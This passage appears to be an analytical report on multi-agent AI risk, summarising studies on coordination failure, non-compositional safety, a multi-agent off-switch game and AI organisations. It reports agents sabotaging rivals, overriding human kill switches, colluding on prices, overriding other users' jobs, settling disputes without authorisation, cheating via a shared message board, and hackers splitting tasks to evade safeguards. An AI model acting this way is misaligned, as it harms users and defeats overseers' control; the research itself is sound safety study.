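Results were much worse when the agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents each spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for a web browser. The agents submitted their work as pull requests, proposed changes to the shared code that take effect once someone merges them. The games were all bad, with baffling interfaces and rules that were very hard to learn.

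As the groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, they merged a smaller share of their pull requests. The drop was steep for the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose groups of 80 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them, so most of the extra agents' work was wasted.

Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of the changes they proposed, but they did so by hardly working together. The typical agent wrote nearly everything in its own files and left other agents' files alone. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, both shared files and merged most of its changes. Telling the agents which kinds of team to form or appointing one of them chief executive made little difference.

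In another experiment, Anthropic's agents managed jobs for a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000.

The flooded queue can support either side of the argument. Agents that block one another get less done, so a larger group may be less capable of anything, including harm. But the flooding was itself harmful, because the system spent its capacity turning away requests, and it happened without any plan or agreement. Traffic from OpenAI's agents had disabled a shared service in much the same way earlier in the summer. Such harm can grow faster than the number of agents, because nothing goes wrong until demand exceeds capacity, and agents that fail to get through may then send requests more often.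 Anthropic did not report how the outcome changed with the number of agents, so its experiment cannot show how steeply the harm grows.

### The cost of working together

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure when a team of agents does better than one agent. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, testing 260 combinations of model, task and team. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so any gain had to come from dividing the work.

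The teams made almost no difference on average (−0.3%), but there were very large effects in both directions. Teams under an orchestrator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. On planning tasks in Minecraft, agents that worked separately, with the system only combining their answers, did 70% worse. Making an object in the game takes a few steps in a fixed order. One agent looked up a recipe that anyone could see instantly, another checked an inventory visible to all, and only the third did something necessary.

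Kim and colleagues also counted turns, the rounds of reasoning and response that a team takes to finish. In their fitted formula, turns grow as roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team from five to ten about triples them. Under a fixed budget, each agent soon has too little left for its own reasoning as the team grows, and they put the practical limit at three or four agents. But the formula rests on averages across quite different kinds of team. Among teams of three, separate agents took 11 turns on average, while agents that debated with one another took 26.

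Kim and colleagues tested teams of one to nine agents and found that the best size depended on the model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro that debated without an orchestrator did best with fewer. Across the whole study, once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks, teams tended to do little better than that agent, or worse. Grötschla and colleagues also found that coordination got worse as the number of connected agents increased.

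Kim and colleagues report that teams of separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and teams under an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how much more often the teams failed. The researchers put the teams' failure rate at only 1.1 to 1.3 times that of single agents. For instance, teams of separate agents succeeded on 37% of tasks, and single agents on 47%.

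These were 2025 models on fixed budgets. A company or an attacker that wants more from a group of agents can pay for more computing power, and OpenAI gave some of its agents enough to run for days.

### Agents that serve different people

Kim and colleagues gave every team a shared goal. In *Worse Together* (October 2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen examined teams in which each agent serves a different person and everyone draws on the same limited resource. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each setting, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In each scenario, they compared a single coordinator serving every user with a team that had one agent per user. Only some of the teams could exchange messages.

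In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each asked an agent to get a list of computing jobs done overnight. Together, the jobs exceeded the shared budget, so the agents had to decide which mattered most. Paliskara and colleagues scored each team by the value of the jobs it finished, as a share of the best possible result.

| Model | One coordinator | Team with messages | Team without messages |
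|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

A smaller share of agents acted in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The average number of active agents therefore changed much less than team size, from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 and from about 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Paliskara and colleagues used different scenarios for different team sizes, so size may not explain all of the drop in share.

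The agents that did act sometimes stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent. Those running on GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually completed work of greater total value, so an operator who looked only at that total might have approved of them.

In the second setting, four agents had a limited time to get their users' changes merged before a software release. The gap was smaller: teams reached about 80% of the best possible value, and coordinators reached more than 90%. The coordinators merged the most valuable changes first, which the teams rarely did.

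The third setting was a fully booked medical clinic, where each patient's agent tried to get an urgent appointment, which meant moving a routine patient to another time. When the facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded for 70% of urgent patients and the coordinator for 85%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 57% and 93%. In 80% of the Opus 5 teams' failures under these conditions, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, but no agent booked the appointment. Opus 5 teams did better overall when their agents could not send messages but could still read shared patient notes, at 81% against 70%.

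In the last setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip in which one user had made a request, such as eating early because of medication. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in roughly a third to a half of runs the agent committed before the request entered its context. Between 65% and 77% of team runs included at least one edit that overrode the request. Agents also made claims about people that their information did not support, in 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs, according to an AI judge that nobody had checked against human judgements.

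These failures do not seem inherent to groups of agents. In the computing setting, adding an agent whose only job was to lead improved the Claude teams at every size. With this leader told to rank jobs by value, the teams did better than the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with 16. At the clinic, three added instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. In the personal-assistant setting, putting one agent in charge of ordering did not help, but blocking an order until the agent had read its messages did. With that rule, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed before succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without changes.

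Poor coordination therefore does not always protect against harm from groups of agents. It would hinder agents attempting a complicated attack, but at the clinic it was why urgent patients went without appointments. Giving the agents a leader and clear procedures makes them more useful, and would presumably make a badly behaved group more effective too.

### Direct measurements of group size

No one appears to have directly measured how the risk of serious harm changes with the number of agents, though two studies come close. A direct test would run the same agents on the same task in groups of, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and record how often harm occurred and how severe it was.

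*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in August 2026) varied group size over a very wide range. The agents played a naming game. In each round, two agents met at random, each picked one of two words, and both gained points if the words matched. Agents remembered only their last few meetings and knew nothing about the group as a whole. To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, the researchers first recorded how likely each model was to choose either word after every possible history, then drew choices from those probabilities.

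Larger groups became more predictable. In one case, agents running on GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African". The chance that the group settled on "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 72%, then 98%, and finally 100% in the largest. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to around 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. In another case, a single agent running on Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".

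Flint and colleagues expect similar effects in collusion and deception, but they did not test for them. They measured a bias in choosing words, among models that are now old, in a game that rewards agreement. Their results do show that a group's behaviour can depend on its size in a way that nobody could predict from one agent, and that a test with five agents can give the opposite result from a test with fifty.

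In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues simulated consulting firms and software teams in which the most profitable solution was unethical. They scored the results for business value and ethics. Groups of agents running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher on business value and lower on ethics than a single agent.

They then sampled 90 consulting firms of 3 to 16 agents, which also varied in their roles and in who could contact whom. The gap in ethics did not depend strongly on size, roles or contacts. In that setting, the gap appeared with the move from one agent to a group, and adding more agents changed it little. The gap nearly closed in the consulting firms and in one of two software tasks when the researchers used a later model, Opus 4.5. The score measures the ethics of a single proposal, so it would not reflect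 any harm that comes from a larger group producing more proposals or acting on them.

### Where faster growth is likely

The models and experiments support the claim under fairly specific conditions. Risk can grow faster than the number of agents when a harm takes several willing agents, such agents are rare but can find one another, and the rest are unlikely to report them. It can also grow this fast when every agent can influence every other, because R then rises with the size of the group. When agents fail together or overload a resource, risk grows this fast only if the damage rises faster than the number of agents involved. In all these cases, the growth levels off once harm is nearly certain or has reached most of the group.

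When a harm takes sustained joint work, adding agents may not increase the risk, because the extra messages, waiting and conflicting changes can set back the work more than each new agent advances it. The 80-agent groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 could not merge most of their own code, and they would probably have struggled with a long, complicated attack too. These coordination problems offer no protection where one agent can do the damage alone or where all the agents make the same mistake without consulting one another.

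Coordination also appears to be getting easier. Sonnet 5 could share files at a scale where earlier models failed, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up their work under organisers nobody had appointed. A company that relies on its agents being bad at teamwork would have to test that assumption again with every new model.

That company can estimate p, the chance that one assistant misbehaves, by testing a single assistant. It has to test groups to estimate how often the assistants would fail together, how many others each would influence, and how likely three willing ones would be to find each other among two hundred. The naming game suggests that these groups need to be about as large as the ones the company plans to run.

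## Why safe individual agents need not make a safe group

A company can learn about two hundred coding assistants by testing one only if the property it tests is compositional, meaning that the group has the property whenever every member does. Never emailing customers is compositional, because any email from the group would have to come from one of its members. A daily spending limit of $100 is not, because two hundred assistants that each stay within it can together spend $20,000 a day. The first premise of the argument for controlling groups is that safety is not compositional either.

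### Two proofs

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* defines an agent as a program that can run other programs, some of them dangerous, and can send numbers to other agents. An agent is safe in isolation if, running alone, it never requests a dangerous program on any input. A group is unsafe if any member requests one. The proof constructs two numbered series of agents, all safe in isolation, such that a pair with one agent from each series is unsafe exactly when their numbers match. This could happen if, for example, one agent only sends the number 7, and another requests a dangerous program only if it receives a 7 from another agent. Both are safe in isolation because the first never requests a program and the second never receives a 7.

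Testing the group directly can take far longer than testing its members. For a restricted class of agents, the paper shows that if a tester has seen nothing dangerous after a certain number of steps, they never will. If that number is N for one agent, it is Nⁿ for a group of n agents. If N is 1,000, testing would take up to a thousand steps for one agent and up to a billion for three.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) reaches a similar result with what it calls an intentionally minimal example of three capabilities, the third of which requires the other two. Suppose one assistant can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, and another can send files out but cannot read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. A map that only shows which single capability leads to which other would miss this danger, because the leak requires both.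 The paper concludes that even the most careful design of the parts cannot guarantee a safe whole. A company can avoid this leak by keeping the two assistants apart, but only if someone examines what they can do together.

Software engineers have long faced the same problem. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) cites work going back to 1995 on components that pass their own tests but clash when combined. The two proofs establish that no general guarantee exists, but they cannot show how often groups fail, and both use agents chosen because they fail in combination. The off-switch game is a harder test of the premise because its agents want the same thing as the human who oversees them.

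### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let a person switch it off. The worry is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay on, since, as co-author Stuart Russell has remarked, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

The robot in the game wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind and moves first. It can act without waiting for the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0 to everyone. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

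Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the robot waits for a human who knows the true value, the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot gains 3 by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it strictly gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

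The gain from waiting shrinks when the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses correctly with probability q, waiting in this example is worth 10q − 3. At q = 0.9, waiting is worth 6, compared with 4 for acting. The two are equal at q = 0.7, and below that the robot does better to bypass the human. A robot that is certain its action is good has a reason to bypass any human who might err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes the same weakness in robots that are too sure what people want.

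Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer to a human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But this means the robot's willingness to defer depends on how its own confidence compares with the human's reliability, and a second agent can change that comparison.

### Two agents under one human

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the game to several agents and analyzes the case of two. Each agent has its own action and the same three choices: act, wait or switch off. The agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. If both wait, the human can allow both actions, either one, or neither. If only one waits, the human decides only about that agent's action.

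Everyone, including the human, receives the same true payoff, but the agents may disagree about what it will be. Each agent knows what the other believes. The human knows the true payoff and usually picks the better option. In the example below, the human approves an action worth +1 about 73% of the time and blocks one worth −1 equally often.

An agent is individually corrigible if it prefers to wait, or is indifferent, when the other agent has switched off. Agrawal and colleagues define corrigibility for a group using a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and there is no equilibrium in which some agent would do worse by waiting.

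The main example is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by one agent. A marketing manager has a kill switch, which an agent can override by launching its campaign directly. If only one campaign runs, it gets the whole budget. If both run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%, so the profit is 0.4 times what the first would have earned alone plus 0.6 times what the second would have. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 around both estimates.

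The table gives the profit that each agent expects from every combination of choices, with agent 1's estimate first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible on its own. With agent 2 switched off, agent 1's expected value is 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so it waits. Agent 2 does the same when agent 1 is switched off.

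Suppose both agents are waiting. Agent 1 can raise its expected profit from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching its campaign. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from launching too and 0.03 from waiting. With agent 2's campaign running, agent 1 still prefers launching (−0.10) to waiting (−0.18). Both agents therefore override the manager, and this is the only equilibrium in which each agent makes a definite choice. By their own estimates, both would have been better off if both had waited.

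The reason is that each agent's choice has different effects when another campaign is already running. When agent 1 is alone, it decides whether to run a campaign that it expects to earn 0.48. When campaign 2 is already running, agent 1 decides whether to move 40% of the budget out of campaign 2, which it expects to lose 0.48, and into a campaign that it expects to earn 0.48. If it waits, the manager might mistakenly run only campaign 2.

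Agrawal and colleagues derive an exact threshold for when an agent waits for a human decision. If the agent's belief about what its action adds follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when |μ| is at most σ²/(2β), where β measures how error-prone the human is. In the example, where β is 1, agent 1 on its own has a mean of 0.48 and a threshold of 0.5, so it waits. With campaign 2 running, the amount at stake in moving the budget is smaller and less uncertain. The mean falls to 0.384 but the threshold falls to 0.16, so agent 1 is too confident to leave the decision to the error-prone manager.

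Individual corrigibility carries over to a group when payoffs are additive, meaning that two campaigns together earn the sum of what each would earn alone. The other agent's campaign then adds the same amount whether an agent acts, waits or switches off, so it cannot affect that agent's choice. This holds for any number of agents, but a small departure from additivity can break it. Suppose two campaigns would each earn 0.4 on average, and running both brings a bonus of 0.15 from customers who see both advertisements. An agent alone waits, because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. If the other campaign is running, the agent's own campaign adds 0.55, so it acts. If both agents hold these beliefs, both acting is an equilibrium, even though they agree about everything.

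The failure requires a fallible human. If the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, because the human will pick the best available option. The definition also counts an agent that needlessly switches itself off as incorrigible, although this may waste a good campaign but takes no control away from the manager. Agrawal and colleagues report the same kind of failure under several other ways of combining payoffs, but leave the plots for a longer version of the paper.

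Real agents may also talk, act in turn or learn from one another, and Agrawal and colleagues expect this could help or hurt. In the advertising example, the two agents could agree to wait, but agent 1 would still expect to gain slightly by breaking the agreement.

An earlier version of the paper illustrates the idea with two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Agrawal and colleagues give each side a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for their governments and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its side gets 4 and the other gets 2. Waiting is best if the other system waits, and acting is best if the other acts, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. In this example, the systems serve different people, and their payoffs differ in a way the formal model doesn't allow.

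### Ethics and the division of labour

Actual language models don't calculate payoffs this precisely. Shen and colleagues simulated consulting firms and software teams, and showed a different way for a group to behave worse than its members. They ran 12 tasks, ten in consulting and two in software, with five models: Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini.

Each consulting task was based on conduct that an American federal agency had penalised. In one, a bank wants to raise lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers include poorer households and some minority communities, which often refinance and pay late fees. The agents took roles such as research director or cost analyst, exchanged emails and produced a proposal. The researchers asked the single agent to simulate a discussion among the same roles, so that role-playing alone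 would not explain any difference between it and the group.

In one example, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested fairer loans instead. A group of agents proposed concentrating on postcodes where households earned less than $45,000 and preparing paperwork to defend the policy to regulators. The single agent scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business value, while the group scored 2.5 and 5.5.

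Seven AI models graded the proposals. Their seven-point ethics scale measured adherence to the principles that Anthropic publishes and trains its models to respect, not ethics in general. With Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than groups. Single agents also refused more often, and a refusal usually earned a near-perfect score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, or about 1.6 standard deviations.

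Human raters judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave proposals from single agents 0.72 and those from groups 0.38, while the AI graders gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. In standard deviations, the gap was half as large for the humans as for the AI graders. Only one person rated each proposal, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

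In the software tasks, the researchers could measure harm without graders. One team built a news recommender that got more views by promoting misinformation, and the other built a system that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a limited budget. Groups running on Opus 4.1 scored about 0.15 lower than single agents on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower scores meant more misinformation or more missed sepsis cases. With Opus 4.5, ethics scores fell as teams grew from one agent to eight, whereas team size had made little difference in the consulting firms.

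Shen and colleagues identify two main mechanisms from the transcripts. The first is that dividing a task can remove the ethical constraint from most of the pieces. Agents with broad roles raised concerns about a proposal, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, just did those jobs. In one run of the news task, one agent documented the aim as minimising misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked the articles most likely to be misinformation first. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were misinformation, against 20% for a single agent in the corresponding run. Neither agent noticed the contradiction, so the result looks more like a mistake than a decision to put article views ahead of the truth.

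The second mechanism is that agents with better judgement failed to correct the others. In the consulting firms, agents ignored colleagues that raised ethical concerns and then left them out of later emails. In the news task, an agent that had written a more balanced algorithm still approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Simple forms of extra review did not close the gap between individual and group safety. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make an agent check its own work less carefully, because each agent assumes that someone else is responsible. They based this explanation on reading transcripts and did not test it separately.

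In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used Claude in an espionage campaign. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the hackers got past Anthropic's safeguards by dividing the work into tasks that each looked harmless and giving them to separate agents.

### Three harmless tasks that conflicted

The consulting agents all worked towards one goal. Anthropic tested agents with incompatible goals, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It asked three instances of the same model to translate the same Python program, each into a different programming language. The instances did not know about each other at first. Each job was ordinary programming work by itself, but only one could succeed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

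The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work and assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents running on every model Anthropic tested sabotaged their rivals, locking them out or deploying malicious programs that repeatedly shut down the rivals' work. Some disguised their code as a rival's. While considering whether to revoke the others' access, an agent running on Claude Mythos Preview described doing so as "potentially harmful to real colleagues".

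How the fights ended depended heavily on the model. Anthropic counted an episode as settled by force if one agent locked out the others, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed on a resolution. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, were settled by force or never ended. In many of the truces, agents removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly".

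The 98% figure overstates how peacefully Mythos 5 behaved, because in some episodes its agents won by force before reversing what they had done and making peace. Anthropic found that more capable models could take forceful action faster and were not reliably more cooperative.

Some truces also left humans out. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to see which language made the program run fastest, although nobody had authorised them to settle the matter themselves. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. A company that checked only for sabotage would have counted this as a success, although two of the three users would not have received what they asked for.

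This experiment supports the first premise less directly than the proofs do, because the group's harm consisted of acts by particular agents, and sabotaging a colleague is plainly misbehaviour. The agents had a flaw that their tasks would not have exposed if each had worked alone.

### Would better individual alignment be enough?

That flaw suggests an objection to all of this evidence. If the individual agents were imperfect to begin with, their flaws may explain the group's failures, and developers might need only to align each agent better. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment does not carry over from agents to groups, but concedes that none of the experiments he cites, including the one by Shen and colleagues, "establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned".

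The objection deserves to be taken seriously. When single agents in the consulting tasks did write a proposal, they averaged only 5.75 out of 7 for ethics. The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident probably would not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Newer models also did better in groups. Shen and colleagues repeated their tasks with Opus 4.5, and the table shows how far below single agents the groups scored on a 0-to-1 ethics scale.

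| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and groups nearly closed except in the news task, where both improved by the same amount. Even there, the Opus 4.5 groups did slightly better than a single Opus 4.1 agent. Sonnet 4 showed a gap about as large as Opus 4.1's, but the GPT models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its colleagues properly formatted emails.

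Großmann replies that if aligning each model is supposed to make it safe to deploy, the alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned models. If groups need a separate standard, then aligning each model did not guarantee that the group would be safe. He is right about the guarantee, but the lack of one does not mean that groups of well-aligned agents would often fail. He also warns that even tiny failure rates add up across millions of uses, but a company can predict that risk from tests of a single agent.

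The off-switch result withstands the objection better than any of the experiments. Its agents already have exactly the human's goals, so giving them better goals would change nothing. They override the human because they are confident in their beliefs and know that the human makes mistakes. But the result applies only to agents that defer because they expect to gain by it. If an agent never overrides its off switch, whatever it expects, that property carries over to the group, as never emailing a customer does. Agrawal and colleagues mention designs that rank an agent's objectives in strict order to guarantee corrigibility, though the work they cite concerns single agents. A drawback is that a self-driving car built this way would let even a toddler switch it off.

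The objection also applies only partly to failures that come from dividing information among agents. The agent that wrote the faulty ranking code may have meant well but not known about the rule it broke, and an agent that sees one harmless-looking piece of a larger crime may have no reason to refuse. Better values would not supply the missing information. A better agent might ask more questions about the purpose of its work. That may partly explain why Opus 4.5 did so well in two of the three settings, but Shen and colleagues did not establish the reason.

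The fights over the program are the weakest evidence that safe agents can make an unsafe group. The agents had enough information to discover the conflict and could have stopped to ask a human, as many eventually did. Developers could plausibly train each agent to do this sooner, and the difference between the older models and Mythos 5 suggests that individual models can improve a great deal.

Whether better individual alignment would prevent these failures also depends on what "aligned" means. A developer could define an aligned agent as one that behaves well around any other agents, including rival or careless ones. Better individual alignment would then prevent most of the failures in these experiments, but nobody could confirm that an agent was aligned by testing it alone. Testers could add simulated agents, which would probably reveal whether the agent was willing to sabotage others.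 They would be less likely to catch the contradiction in the news recommender, because it became visible only when someone compared two agents' work.

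## How agents come to act together and how misconduct spreads

Suppose a hundred of the company's two hundred coding assistants disable the same slow safety test in the same week. An orchestrator may have told them to, or they may have agreed on it in messages. Some may have seen others do it and copied them. Or each assistant may have decided to do it independently, because they all run on the same model and the test was slowing them down. The company needs to know which happened, because blocking the assistants' messages would stop the behaviour in some cases and do nothing in others.

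### Four routes to the same behaviour

Misconduct is easiest to trace when one agent instructs others to carry it out. If an orchestrator told its subagents to disable a test, their records would contain those assignments and show where they came from. If the company changed the orchestrator's instructions and the subagents then left the test alone, there would be little doubt about the cause. Cutting off the orchestrator prevents new assignments, but subagents may still finish the ones they have.

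If the assistants persuaded one another through messages, those that read the suggestion would then disable the test, while most that never received it would not. Records alone can be misleading, because an assistant may have been about to disable the test anyway when it read the suggestion. Withholding messages from a random half of the assistants would provide better evidence. Cutting off communication is effective against this kind of persuasion unless the assistants have saved the idea in notes they will read later.

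Tacit coordination happens when agents adjust to what they see others do, without exchanging messages. An assistant might see in the repository's history that other assistants had disabled the test, and do the same. The company could detect this by hiding the history from some assistants and checking whether they behave differently. Blocking messages would not prevent this, and hiding everyone's changes is hardly practical when the assistants share one repository.

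Finally, the assistants may behave alike without any contact. This is correlation rather than coordination, because no assistant adjusts to any other. The company could check for it by giving each assistant its own isolated copy of the repository. If just as many disable the test, contact isn't the cause, and cutting off communication wouldn't help. The company would have to change something the assistants share, such as the model, the instructions or the slow test itself.

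Real cases mix these routes. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents set up a message board about five hours before the main one. The main board's founder did not know about the earlier board, so this looks like correlation. Most other agents then joined through the founder's influence, by finding its board, but according to Wijk and colleagues the founder apparently thought they had all discovered messaging at the same time.

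Correlation can also make messages more effective. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed far too short to make sense without more context. They suggest that the agents could fill in the rest because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

### Price-fixing without messages

Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, with and without private messages, in a version of the pricing game that economists call Bertrand competition. The agents all bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers who meet only once undercut one another until the price is close to cost.

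The agents began to collude almost immediately when they had a private channel. In the first round one of them wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, the agents still used a public price board to match one another's prices to the penny.

Economic theory explains how sellers can keep prices high without an agreement, as long as they can see each other's prices and so notice undercutting. Suppose three sellers each earn 10 per round by charging a high price. A seller that undercuts the others takes nearly all of the combined 30 for one round, but earns nothing afterward if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost. Keeping the price high therefore pays better if the sellers compete for more than three rounds, or more than eight rounds if there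 are eight sellers.

The experiment without messages is weaker evidence than it appears. Sellers in fierce competition also end up charging the same price, though a low one, and Anthropic did not publish the prices its silent agents charged. Identical agents might also calculate identical prices without looking at the board. Adding a scripted seller that changed its price at random would help test this, because only agents that watch the board would respond to it.

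If Anthropic's interpretation is right, cutting communication removed the written agreement but did not stop the price-matching. An overseer reading the agents' messages would have caught the collusion in the first version of the game but missed it in the second, because there were no messages to read.

### Identical choices

In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started work simultaneously. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, named "mvp-game-loop". Correlation is the most likely explanation because the agents started at the same time, but they shared a forum and a repository, so some may have copied the name.

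A writing workshop gives cleaner evidence. Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction and gave them no guidance on the subject. Several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in one run could not message or watch those in another, so neither messages nor tacit coordination can explain the repeated title.

Agents that could talk to one another still made similar choices. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

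Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone earns less if all defect than if all cooperate. The agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at once, which sharply reduced their rewards.

The agents could communicate, so the result alone does not rule out an agreement to defect together. But such an agreement would have been odd, since it hurt every player. Tacit coordination also fits poorly, because an agent can react to another's defection only in the next round. The most likely explanation is that identical agents reasoned their way to the same move at the same time. Repeating the game without messages would be a simple check.

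The same tendency to think alike therefore raised the sellers' profits and ruined the players' rewards. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude, but it still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation. The company with two hundred assistants is close to Anthropic's experiments because its assistants all run on one model with similar instructions.

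### Spread between agents and from a shared environment

Misconduct can reach many agents in two ways, according to William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation. It can pass from one agent to another, as an idea or an example. Or something in an environment the agents share, such as a website or a company's main code repository, can cause many of them to misbehave.

When misconduct spreads from agent to agent, isolating the misbehaving agents early can stop it, because new cases depend on how many agents already misbehave. Isolation does little good when the cause is a feature of the environment, because the next agent to encounter that feature will misbehave too.

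In the Hugging Face incident, impossible tasks gave many agents the same reason to look for a way to cheat, and the message board then spread methods and plans. It is less clear that participation in the attack itself spread from agent to agent. Many agents joined once one of them confirmed that the attack was working, but they all read the same board, so a single announcement could have reached most of them directly.

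Anderson thinks AI companies underestimate failures of this kind. He argues that agents can be dangerous if some situation makes them misbehave and many of them meet it together, even if the model has no hidden goal that it pursues wherever it runs. Many arguments about catastrophic risk concern models with such a goal. If he is right, evidence that a model lacks one would give false comfort. Nobody knows how often one feature of an environment could make a large share of a company's agents misbehave.

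### Ideas that spread themselves

Research on self-spreading text goes back at least to Lee and Tiwari (2024), who described malicious prompts that replicate across connected agents much like a computer virus. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a version that spreads through persuasion. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on.

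One of their experiments used a team of six coding agents. The researchers gave one agent a belief and a drive to spread it, with direct messages as its only tool. The other five had programming tasks. At the end, each of the five wrote down what to remember, and an AI judge scored these notes from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if it scored a 3, which meant that it clearly advocated the belief. The beliefs were concern for whales, concern for the welfare of AI systems, the supremacy of one country, and the supremacy of AI over humans. To find wording that spread well, the researchers had another language model rewrite the initial instructions over several generations and kept the most successful versions.

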